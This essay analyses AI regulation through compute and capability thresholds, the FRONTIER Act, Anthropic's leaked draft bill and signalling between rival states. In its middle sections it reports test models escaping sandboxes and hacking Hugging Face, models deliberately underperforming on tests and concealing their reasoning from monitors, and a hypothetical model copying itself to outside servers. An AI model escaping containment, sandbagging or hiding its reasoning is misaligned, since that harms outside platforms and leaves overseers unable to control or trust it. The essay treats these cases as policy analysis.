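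She proposes thresholds that move, for example by covering the models trained with the most compute in a given year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) leaves compute out and defines a frontier system as a general-purpose one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Both the moving threshold and the one-year rule would keep an inspector's workload manageable. But under either one, as under the EU's "high-impact" test, a model leaves the category once its rivals have moved far enough ahead, however dangerous it is.

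### Better algorithms need less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the most serious source of error for a fixed number. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take, after t years,

C = C₀ / r^t

Suppose r is 3 and the capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. After three years it will take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both California's threshold and Europe's.

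The assumed rate is close to the best-documented estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere, found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months in language models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall per year | What a 10^26 capability takes after three years | When it drops below 10^25 |
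| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | After 46 months |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | After 27 months |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 | After 17 months |

At the slowest of these rates, the European threshold would still cover the capability after three years. California's would stop covering it almost immediately at any of these rates, because the example starts at exactly 10^26.

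No single rate of efficiency improvement is right for every model. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the gains depend on a model's scale. Most of the gain they could account for came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that switch helps large models much more than small ones. Efficiency has therefore improved more slowly for small models than the headline figure suggests. The estimate by Ho and colleagues also stops in 2023 and is based on text prediction, so it misses later advances in teaching models to reason.

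Pilz, Heim and Brown offer a partial defence of compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A better algorithm lets more developers reach an existing capability, but it also lets the developers with the most compute reach new ones. New dangerous capabilities should therefore usually appear first in the largest training runs. A compute threshold would give regulators some warning before such a capability spread to smaller developers, although it would not cover those developers once they reached it. The defence fails if leading companies can develop new capabilities with training runs below the threshold.

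### What the training count leaves out

A model can also gain capability after training, when people run it. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model that uses 10^11 parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. A user with a hard problem might instead have it write 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, with long chains of reasoning, and keep the best. That takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times more, and is more likely to produce a correct answer, though the model's training compute is the same.

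Ansari thinks this shift is large enough to make the claim that "training compute determines capability" false at the frontier. He also points to the software around a model, which can give it tools, lasting memory and the ability to work through a task in many steps. None of the compute thresholds he surveys places a duty on inference. He still considers training compute useful for preliminary screening, which is roughly the role Heim and Koessler proposed for it.

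The inference argument has limits, because inference needs chips too. An operator that wanted to run a hundred thousand copies of a model for months would need a large data centre, which a regulator could find much as it finds one used for training. But a single long attempt at a cyberattack needs far less hardware, and one success may be enough to cause serious harm.

The remaining source of error is that developers can improve an existing model or use its outputs to train another, so some of the capability comes from work they did not have to repeat. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model. Most of the methods raised benchmark scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using twenty times. They typically cost less than 1% as much as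 the original training.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then makes an improvement of this kind. If the gain equals a fivefold increase in compute, the model performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. California and the EU both count later fine-tuning, but only by the operations it uses, which here add about 1 percent. The official total is therefore about 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold.

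A limit based on a model's loss would avoid some of these errors, because loss falls when algorithms improve and the limit would therefore account for efficiency automatically. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of his company's models over time. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but warned that this kind of loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would therefore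 miss much of what makes recent models powerful, as well as inference.

### How many models are above the lines?

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models and estimates their training compute. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. During 2024, developers announced about two such models a month. Models above 10^26 FLOP were much rarer. The first that Epoch identified was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

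Forecasters expected the number of models above each compute threshold to grow quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning gave 90% ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP for the end of 2028. Epoch projected in 2025 that there would be about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for the European threshold looks likely to hold so far. If developers kept to the 2024 pace of two models a month from June 2025, they would add 84 by the end of 2028, bringing the total to about 114, which is within the forecast range. Bertuzzi's forecast of tens of new models within months suggests a faster pace.

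The forecasts for 10^26 are more doubtful because they assumed that leading developers would keep rapidly increasing their training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of frontier systems had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 to about 1.3 × 10^27 for a leading model in March 2026. But at least one leading company was training its models with far less.

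### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to a Chinese news report on his remarks, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some were well below that figure. The totals include training done after a model has learned to predict text, such as reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026).

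This is much better evidence than an outside estimate, because Anthropic knows its own figures and had commercial reasons to keep them secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors. Anthropic has an interest in the debate over thresholds, but the disclosure seems to go against that interest. Since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change might newly cover more of its models than of theirs.

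The disclosure weakens the argument that new capabilities appear first above the threshold. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers compute an important foundation of AI development, but wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

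The disclosure also shows that careful outside estimates can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who publishes detailed compute estimates, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he suggested that they might have taken only a quarter of that. He still thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26, which would be consistent with a statement about "most" Claude models. Counts of models above California's threshold depend on guesses like these, and a fourfold error can easily move a model across it.

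The gap between the two legal thresholds matters because SB 53 does not require a transparency report when Anthropic releases a Claude model that falls between them. Anthropic might publish the same information anyway, but a law loses much of its purpose if it relies on the most safety-minded companies to volunteer information.

backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring large clusters of chips. If frontier models take less compute than people assumed, a developer outside the agreement can build a dangerous one sooner on an unmonitored cluster. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If the first version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it, which is a large training run. Even if these guesses of his are right,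 the figure will keep falling.

### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI itself revealed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, as Constantin reports. By November, the Governor of California was citing "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms.

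No company had to report the Hugging Face break-in under California's SB 53. The state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold depends mainly on death or injury, which a data breach does not normally cause, and the law's rule on deception is hard to apply to a break-in on someone else's computers.

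McCandlish gave a different explanation, saying, according to 凤凰网, that the incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. Both explanations could be correct. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident concerns frontier models, so a model below 10^26 cannot cause a reportable loss of control, whatever it does. But his explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models, because laboratories normally keep their compute figures secret, and McCandlish said that Anthropic does not know other developers' figures.

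Even if the compute threshold did exclude the models, lowering it would not have made the incident reportable, because the definition of harm is too narrow to cover it. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP could have broken into Hugging Face in the same way, injured nobody and triggered no report.

OpenAI's request to California fits this reading. In August it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information. That would define an incident by what the model did, whether or not anyone got hurt. The changes Constantin lists do not include a lower compute threshold. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, instead blamed Newsom's choice of a narrower law over SB 1047. The state's later proposals would require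 companies to report more kinds of incidents.

OpenAI had no duty to report the incidents, but California took legal action anyway. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company over them, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November he sued, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). But a lawsuit comes after the damage. Officials could pursue this one partly because OpenAI had told the public what happened, and a reporting duty matters most when a company would rather not disclose an incident.

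The incident is therefore a less clear test of compute thresholds than McCandlish's remark suggests. It shows a failure of SB 53, since a model can do something alarming without triggering the duty to report, but not that the models' training compute was below the law's threshold.

### Missed dangers and needless coverage

Efficiency, inference and reuse make a compute threshold more likely to miss a dangerous model, while cheaper chips make it more likely to cover a harmless one. Orrick warned in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that a law aimed at a few rich companies could gradually reach many more.

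Both errors are visible in recent models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. Anyone has been able to download it since July 2024, and no known catastrophe has followed. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below the Californian threshold. A law meant to give early warning of danger should have covered these models, although advancing the frontier doesn't prove that they are dangerous.

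Raising a compute threshold covers fewer harmless models but can miss more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Erben and colleagues want to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants to lower California's from 10^26 to 10^25. The two recommendations make sense only if one considers which error each side is trying to avoid and how harmful that error would be.

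A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Count the cost of covering one harmless model as 1, and let M be the benefit of catching one dangerous model that the law would otherwise miss. Suppose a lower threshold brings in some new models, and a share p of them is dangerous. Lowering it is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × 1, or p > 1 / (1 + M)

If M is 1,000, a lower threshold is worthwhile as long as more than about one in a thousand of the newly covered models is dangerous. M could easily be that large under SB 53 because the paperwork is light. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the Act sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

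The calculation changes if the law bans models above the threshold. A ban on a harmless model could cost its developer billions of dollars and deprive the public of a useful product. If M falls to 10, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only when more than one in eleven of the newly covered models is dangerous. A threshold that suits a reporting duty is therefore probably too low for a ban. A state that banned all models above its reporting threshold would stop many harmless ones and still miss dangerous ones trained with less compute.

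## Would a line drawn at dangerous capabilities work better?

A capability threshold would track danger more closely than a compute threshold, because it depends on what a model can do rather than how its developer built it. But tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. Companies have written nearly all the existing capability thresholds, and the two main federal proposals in the United States would mostly let them continue to do so.

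### From a harm to a test

To set a capability threshold, drafters name a harm, specify the ability that would let a model cause it, choose a test for that ability, and attach a consequence to the result. For cyberattacks, the harm might be a long power cut, and the ability breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Testers could build a simulated network and see how far the model gets. If it gets in, the company would have to withhold it from release until its safeguards reliably block such attacks.

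Each step requires a judgement that counting operations does not. The drafters must decide how well defended the network should be and whether one success in ten attempts is enough.

Cyberattacks are the easiest of these dangers to test for, since testers can run nearly the whole attack in simulation. They cannot responsibly let a model help build a real pathogen, so they test for biological weapons with stand-ins such as exam questions and harmless laboratory work. Loss of control is even harder to test for, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, objects that none of these dangers has an agreed evaluation method. The framework would have a government centre develop the methods later, together with the companies whose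 models it would test.

### The lines that companies have drawn

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model is rated "High" if it could make known ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts much lower, at just over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards.

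Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its September 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company also sets alert levels below the thresholds, so that it should have warning before a model reaches one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one for help with novel weapons. The company treated its Claude Opus 5.5 model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

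The companies' capability thresholds are closer to danger lines than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because each company has said what it fears. But the companies can change them. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules too. A company can therefore keep a threshold's wording but weaken what it has committed to do when a model reaches it.

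### The law asks for a line but does not draw it

Laws have mostly adopted this practice unchanged. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and many other leading companies already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state bills mirroring industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. As a result, California can punish a company for breaking the company's own framework, but has not decided which capabilities are too dangerous.

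The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. A company that signs it must define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also take account of a model's tendencies. The company decides what level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and explains that decision to the AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it or refrain from steps such as releasing the model.

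The Code leaves each company to define its own tiers. Suppose one company's top tier for cyberattacks is breaking into an ordinary office network, and another's is breaking into a power station. Both could comply, although their models would reach the top tier perhaps a year apart. The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This makes companies plan ahead, but a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one. The highest tier in a framework therefore isn't necessarily the point at which the company would stop.

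### A test with a clear result

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated company network. The network was hardened, and the testers had planted no weaknesses in it. Both models compromised it without help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

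The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. So the result doesn't show that a customer could have used either model to break into a guarded company. It is still strong evidence of the underlying ability, and the Institute said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cyberattacks. The 2025 definition of that rating includes models that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

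A compute threshold could not have supplied this information, which also shows how quickly models can overtake a capability threshold. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the Institute's small, weakly defended test network. Less than eight months later, a model beat the hardest one.

The result had few automatic consequences. No British statute attaches a duty to it. Under California's SB 53, a successful attack on a simulated network is not a critical safety incident, because it harmed nobody and the testers had asked for it. The law would matter if OpenAI broke a promise in its own framework about what it would do after a Critical rating. The rating also did not keep GPT-6.2 Astra off the market, since OpenAI had released it in November. The company relies on safeguards, and now also requires evidence-based safety arguments and a review before a model moves from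 research to staff use, or from staff use to release.

That may be a reasonable way to manage a dangerous ability. But a foreign government that had read the 2025 framework would have expected development to stop at Critical, at least for a time, and would instead have seen a product on sale.

### A line drawn without a threshold

The American government has already restricted a model over its capabilities without a written threshold. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the Trump administration was worried about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. On 12 June 2026 it used export control powers to forbid the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The Institute calls this a de facto licensing regime and says that commentators with quite different views concluded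 that Congress needed to write a proper framework.

This response to feared capabilities was more forceful than anything in the state laws, and nobody could have predicted it from a statute. Both proposals that followed would replace such improvised decisions with a defined power.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That September, it was awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

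Like SB 53, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make large developers publish frameworks that include the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 53, it would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, with a review at least every year. Officials could perhaps use that power to impose a common capability threshold, but the bill does not contain one.

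The largest developers would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which makes the expected damage $300 billion. On a direct comparison, the model would fail if its anticipated benefits were $200 billion but pass if they were $400 billion. The bill gives no formula, and a verifier might weigh catastrophe more heavily than this. But the bill sets no fixed limit on how dangerous a model may be if its benefits are large enough.

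The bill's real stopping power is the emergency order. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure puts speed first:

- A verifier who finds such a risk has 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.
- The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company if the danger leaves no time.
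- The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, but apart from constitutional claims it cannot go to court yet.
- A final order needs written findings and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on new findings, and a court can review it.

So a model could stay suspended for 135 days before the secretary had to justify a renewal. The order would also cover modified versions and later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, including distilled models that compute thresholds can miss. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

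"Imminent" is a weaker condition than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the secretary could act because the risk exists now, even if the disaster were years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

The bigger limitation is that this power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less. The secretary could not suspend a model below that threshold under this bill, however dangerous it turned out to be. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill tells officials to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency when they set it, and those improvements are a reason for a lower threshold.

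The bill's sponsors present its narrow focus as a strength. Obernolte says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models while giving companies clear rules. A safety group had complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call. The bill would also override the three state frontier laws that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names as the bill's targets.

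### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, reached the scale of harm in California's law, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and that no other agency could suspend a model.

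| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Stated harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same |
| How close the risk must be | "Present or impending" | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the government | Registered, but self-certified |

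Both proposals specify how bad the disaster must be, but not how likely. An official who estimated the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand could not tell from the text whether that was high enough to meet the threshold.

Critics mainly attacked the burden on the government. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also objects that officials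 could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that a power to halt models is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. The company wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with dangerous workplaces, and did not want a standard so high that nobody could use the power. He also said the government would keep its other national security powers.

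In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects the comparison with workplaces because some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. He thinks the government can already do this in practice, but that the Fable 5 episode showed how badly it goes without a formal procedure.

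The episode also gives Anthropic a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, as well as a commercial one. Wrongly suspending a leading model for 45 days could cost its developer billions of dollars, and an administration could threaten to do so for political reasons. But a company can recover from a 45-day suspension, whereas a court that takes a week to rule may be too late to stop a model from copying itself to outside servers. Requiring that the danger be imminent could also delay an order too long. The requirement suits a planned cyberattack, which has a date and a target, but a gradual loss of control might give warnings for months and not look imminent until it was too late for an order to help.

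Anthropic's earlier proposal was more flexible. In June, Anthropic (2026) suggested that provisional measures could take effect immediately in an emergency and lapse if a court did not uphold them. It also suggested licensing evaluators, or rating them and assigning the best at random so that companies could not choose a lenient one. It anticipated replacing the compute test with a capability threshold as dangerous models became cheaper to train. After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds.

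### What a test can miss

Breaking into a network shows that a model has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may still have that ability and have been unlucky, poorly equipped or unwilling.

Luck is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose that a model would succeed in 5% of attempts. The chance that ten test runs all fail is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

so testers would miss the ability more often than not. An attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At the $168 that the British test cost, that comes to about $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

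Repeating a test doesn't help if every run has the same flaw. Testers may give the model worse tools than a determined attacker would, or leave out the cheap improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, as in the industry reports that China's TC260 cited. One remedy is to set the threshold below the dangerous level, as Google DeepMind does with its alert levels. Testers can also train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't show by default.

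The margin has to be very large for open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of compute. A result that depends on a model's refusals is therefore weak evidence about the modified copies people can make after downloading it.

Capability tests also come late, because they require a model to test. Developers can reduce the delay by testing partly trained versions, and those who follow the EU's Code also forecast when they will reach their next risk tier. MAIAM suggests using training compute, which developers know earlier, as the floor and tests of dangerous capabilities for the upper tiers. This is close to Heim and Koessler's initial filter, and it works as long as the floor is low enough.

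Whoever runs the tests depends heavily on the developer. The British Institute could test the OpenAI models with their safeguards off only because the company agreed. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, and propose four levels of assurance for independent audits. Current practice reaches the first level at best. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet technically feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company updates its systems, so they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those change.

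Monitoring is also getting harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what that reasoning reveals when told to. Testers have used written reasoning to check whether a model was holding back, and the Institute says no other method can fully replace it yet. This is a small problem for a test like the simulated network, where success directly demonstrates the capability, but a much larger one when a developer wants to use a model's failure on a test as evidence that it is safe.

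Capability thresholds are therefore more useful for triggering precautions than for lifting them. If a model successfully attacks a hardened network, that justifies stronger safeguards even if the test was imperfect. Repeated failures are weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, and a company that wants to release it may overstate that evidence.

### Rules based on the developer

A law could instead cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company with a very large research budget can produce dangerous models in many ways, some of which take little training compute. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can cause harm without being released.

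Both federal proposals use company size, though only in addition to compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is "large" if over three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The outside verifiers are for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The size test in Anthropic's June proposal is more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending. Because the FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, a start-up with no sales would escape its upper tiers however much it spent, as it escapes California's stricter duties. It could still meet Anthropic's test through research spending alone.

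A spending threshold is harder to avoid than a compute threshold, since a company can train a model more efficiently but can't easily hide billions of dollars from its accountants. It also identifies organisations worth inspecting, including those that use powerful models only internally. But spending is an even cruder measure of danger than compute, because a company's budget can double without any of its models gaining a new ability. A spending threshold could also miss a secret military project, which would frighten a rival most, because the project might have no revenue and publish no accounts.

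## What can a rival learn from another country's statute?

A rival can use a published compute threshold to learn which companies a country supervises, but it can learn very little about where that country's leaders think AI becomes dangerous. A well-known number could help governments that already want to limit AI development agree on where to stop. The threshold is poor evidence that a government wants such a limit, because a government gives up little by passing a law that mostly requires paperwork, and the European and Californian laws do not cover military programmes.

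### Meeting at a conspicuous number

Enemies sometimes settle on a limit without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) used informal experiments to explain how. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to name a sum of money that they would win only if everyone named the same sum, almost all named a power of ten. Schelling called such a conspicuous answer a focal point. People choose it because they expect others to choose it, so it doesn't have to be the best answer.

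The Korean War had limits of this kind, although neither side had signed anything. According to the account reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu, the river on China's border, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons. The other side left American bases in Japan alone and bombed nothing in South Korea. Each side could easily recognise a river, a coastline or a class of weapon, and could see where the other had stopped. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* quotes Schelling's line that such bargaining has to end at "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat".

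The figure of 10^26 could be such a point. It is a power of ten, and American and South Korean lawmakers have both used it, so officials and engineers in many countries know it. If an accident frightened Washington and Beijing into seeking a pause within days, they would have no time to invent a new measure, and 10^26 would be an obvious place to start, even though it began as a placeholder.

A focal point helps only governments that want to coordinate. In the two-country game described earlier, a conspicuous limit might lead both countries to choose caution if they greatly fear a catastrophe. But no limit will help if each country does better by racing regardless of what the other does.

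There are also round numbers other than 10^26 to choose from. The EU uses 10^25, and a government planning a large training run might prefer 10^27. Schelling thought differences of kind made better limits than differences of degree. "No poison gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and when. A compute threshold marks only a difference of degree, since a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations is the same kind of thing as one of 9 × 10^25.

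The rule against using nuclear weapons is a more encouraging precedent. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers disarmed drastically. It had not happened by the time Schelling (2005) looked back on the period since Hiroshima in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*. *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* describes a meeting in February 1953 at which the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to "break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. The distinction survived, partly because governments expected each other to observe it, so a line can hold even when its basis is disputed.

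But governments strengthened that line by not crossing it, even in wars they were losing. Developers, by contrast, cross compute thresholds and keep going. In California, a developer that passes 10^26 operations publishes some documents and continues, and each uneventful crossing makes it harder to treat the number as a limit later.

### What does the law cost the people who pass it?

Any government can say that it fears AI. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make such statements believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, which a government that didn't care would seldom do. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or other groups at home will punish them for breaking.

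In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do sometimes bluff, which the model doesn't explain.

A statute looks like a better signal than a speech because legislators spend months on it and their successors have to repeal it in public. A law that halted large training runs would also be an enormous sacrifice, since the country would give up revenue and perhaps its lead. Voters might punish a leader who abandoned such a law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that, according to voter surveys, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November partly because of concerns about AI and data centres.

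The thresholds now in force are weak signals to a rival because governments have lost little by adopting or dropping them. Companies pay most of the cost of a disclosure law, and that cost is small for a large developer. President Trump revoked the order containing the first American threshold on the day he returned to office, with no obvious political penalty.

Hand-tying would also be risky here, for the reason Fearon's model suggests. A government that had publicly promised to stop any rival at 10^26 might feel bound to sabotage a harmless project, because backing down would humiliate it at home.

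Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost: instalment costs, which a state bears over time, and reducible costs, which it bears at the start but can partly recover by following through. In Quek's experiments, every kind of cost made a signal more credible when it was high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. By this logic, a state could make its threshold more credible to a rival by hiring and training inspectors, who are worth the expense mainly if the state enforces the rule.

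A law can also restrain a country without revealing any fear. Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that political scientists used to confuse commitment with signalling, and credits Fearon with separating them. A government might agree to halt large training runs in exchange for a trade deal, even if it thought the danger absurd. A rival would learn nothing about that government's danger line, but could still benefit from the halt as long as the government couldn't easily reverse it.

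### How far should an observer's beliefs move?

Suppose a foreign observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a country's leaders fear losing control of AI, and then sees what laws the country passes. How much the observer should revise that estimate depends on how much more likely fearful leaders are than unworried ones to pass a given law. The probabilities below are invented for illustration because nobody has measured the real ones.

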